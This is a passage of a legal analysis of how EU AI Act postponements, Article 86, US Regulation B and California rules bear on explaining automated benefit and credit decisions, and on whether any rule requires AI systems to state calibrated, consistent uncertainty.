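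### Which duties the EU postponed

The regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones nearly all of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, including Articles 13, 14 and 15. The postponed provisions will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by EU product safety laws. According to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities contributed to heavier compliance burdens than expected.

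Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the regulation did not postpone. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the Act's general starting date has not changed.

Even so, Article 86 may have little effect for some time. It covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were in use before the new dates, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts them from almost the whole Act, including Article 86. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

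A benefits office that installed its model in 2026 and never changed the design could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until 2030. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists decisions about benefits and that lawmakers chose not to postpone Article 86. A court may have to settle this. Meanwhile, the claimant can rely on the GDPR, which doesn't depend on these dates.

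### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, US federal law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just write that she failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, they must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

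This comes close to requiring a faithful explanation, because a reason that is true of the applicant doesn't count if it played no part in the refusal. But the commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so she may learn less than the Austrian customer was entitled to know.

States have added their own rules. Regulations that California approved in September 2025 cover businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as lending, housing and jobs. A person can ask such a business about the software's logic and how the business used its output to decide her case. Businesses that already used such software must comply by January 1, 2027. These regulations would not cover the imaginary benefits office because it is a public body, and Regulation B would not cover it because a housing supplement is not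 a loan.

### Whether any rule requires stated uncertainty

None of these European or US rules expressly requires a system to state its uncertainty about each case, or to give probabilities that agree with each other. A provider could declare that its system decides 92% of claims correctly and have it return only "eligible" or "ineligible". In a batch of 1,000 claims, the office would expect about 80 mistakes but would not know which claims to check.

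The office has a stronger argument under Article 13 if the system returns a probability. The provider must supply, where applicable, information for interpreting the output. The office could reasonably insist on knowing which readout produced "75%" and whether about 75% of claimants given that figure turn out to be eligible. But a provider could avoid these questions by returning only a label, so the article may discourage providers from showing uncertainty.

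Article 15 requires systems to be resilient to "inconsistencies", which is different from requiring their outputs to be coherent. Suppose a model gives a claimant a 50% chance of being eligible and an 80% chance of being ineligible. A system that detected the 130% total and sent the claim to a caseworker would arguably comply, even if its model went on contradicting itself. The article also requires systems to "perform consistently", but this refers to their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over time, not to agreement between two answers about the same claimant.

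The judgment in C-203/22 could help the claimant from the first section see both her score of 19% and the cut-off of 20%, because both are part of the procedure actually applied. It is less likely to help her discover that the other readout gave 40%. The Court suggested explaining how different personal data would have changed the result, but the 40% comes from questioning the model differently about the same data.

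Technical standards could fill some of these gaps without a new law. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". Those metrics could include calibration within groups and the size of contradictions between related answers, both of which researchers can already measure.
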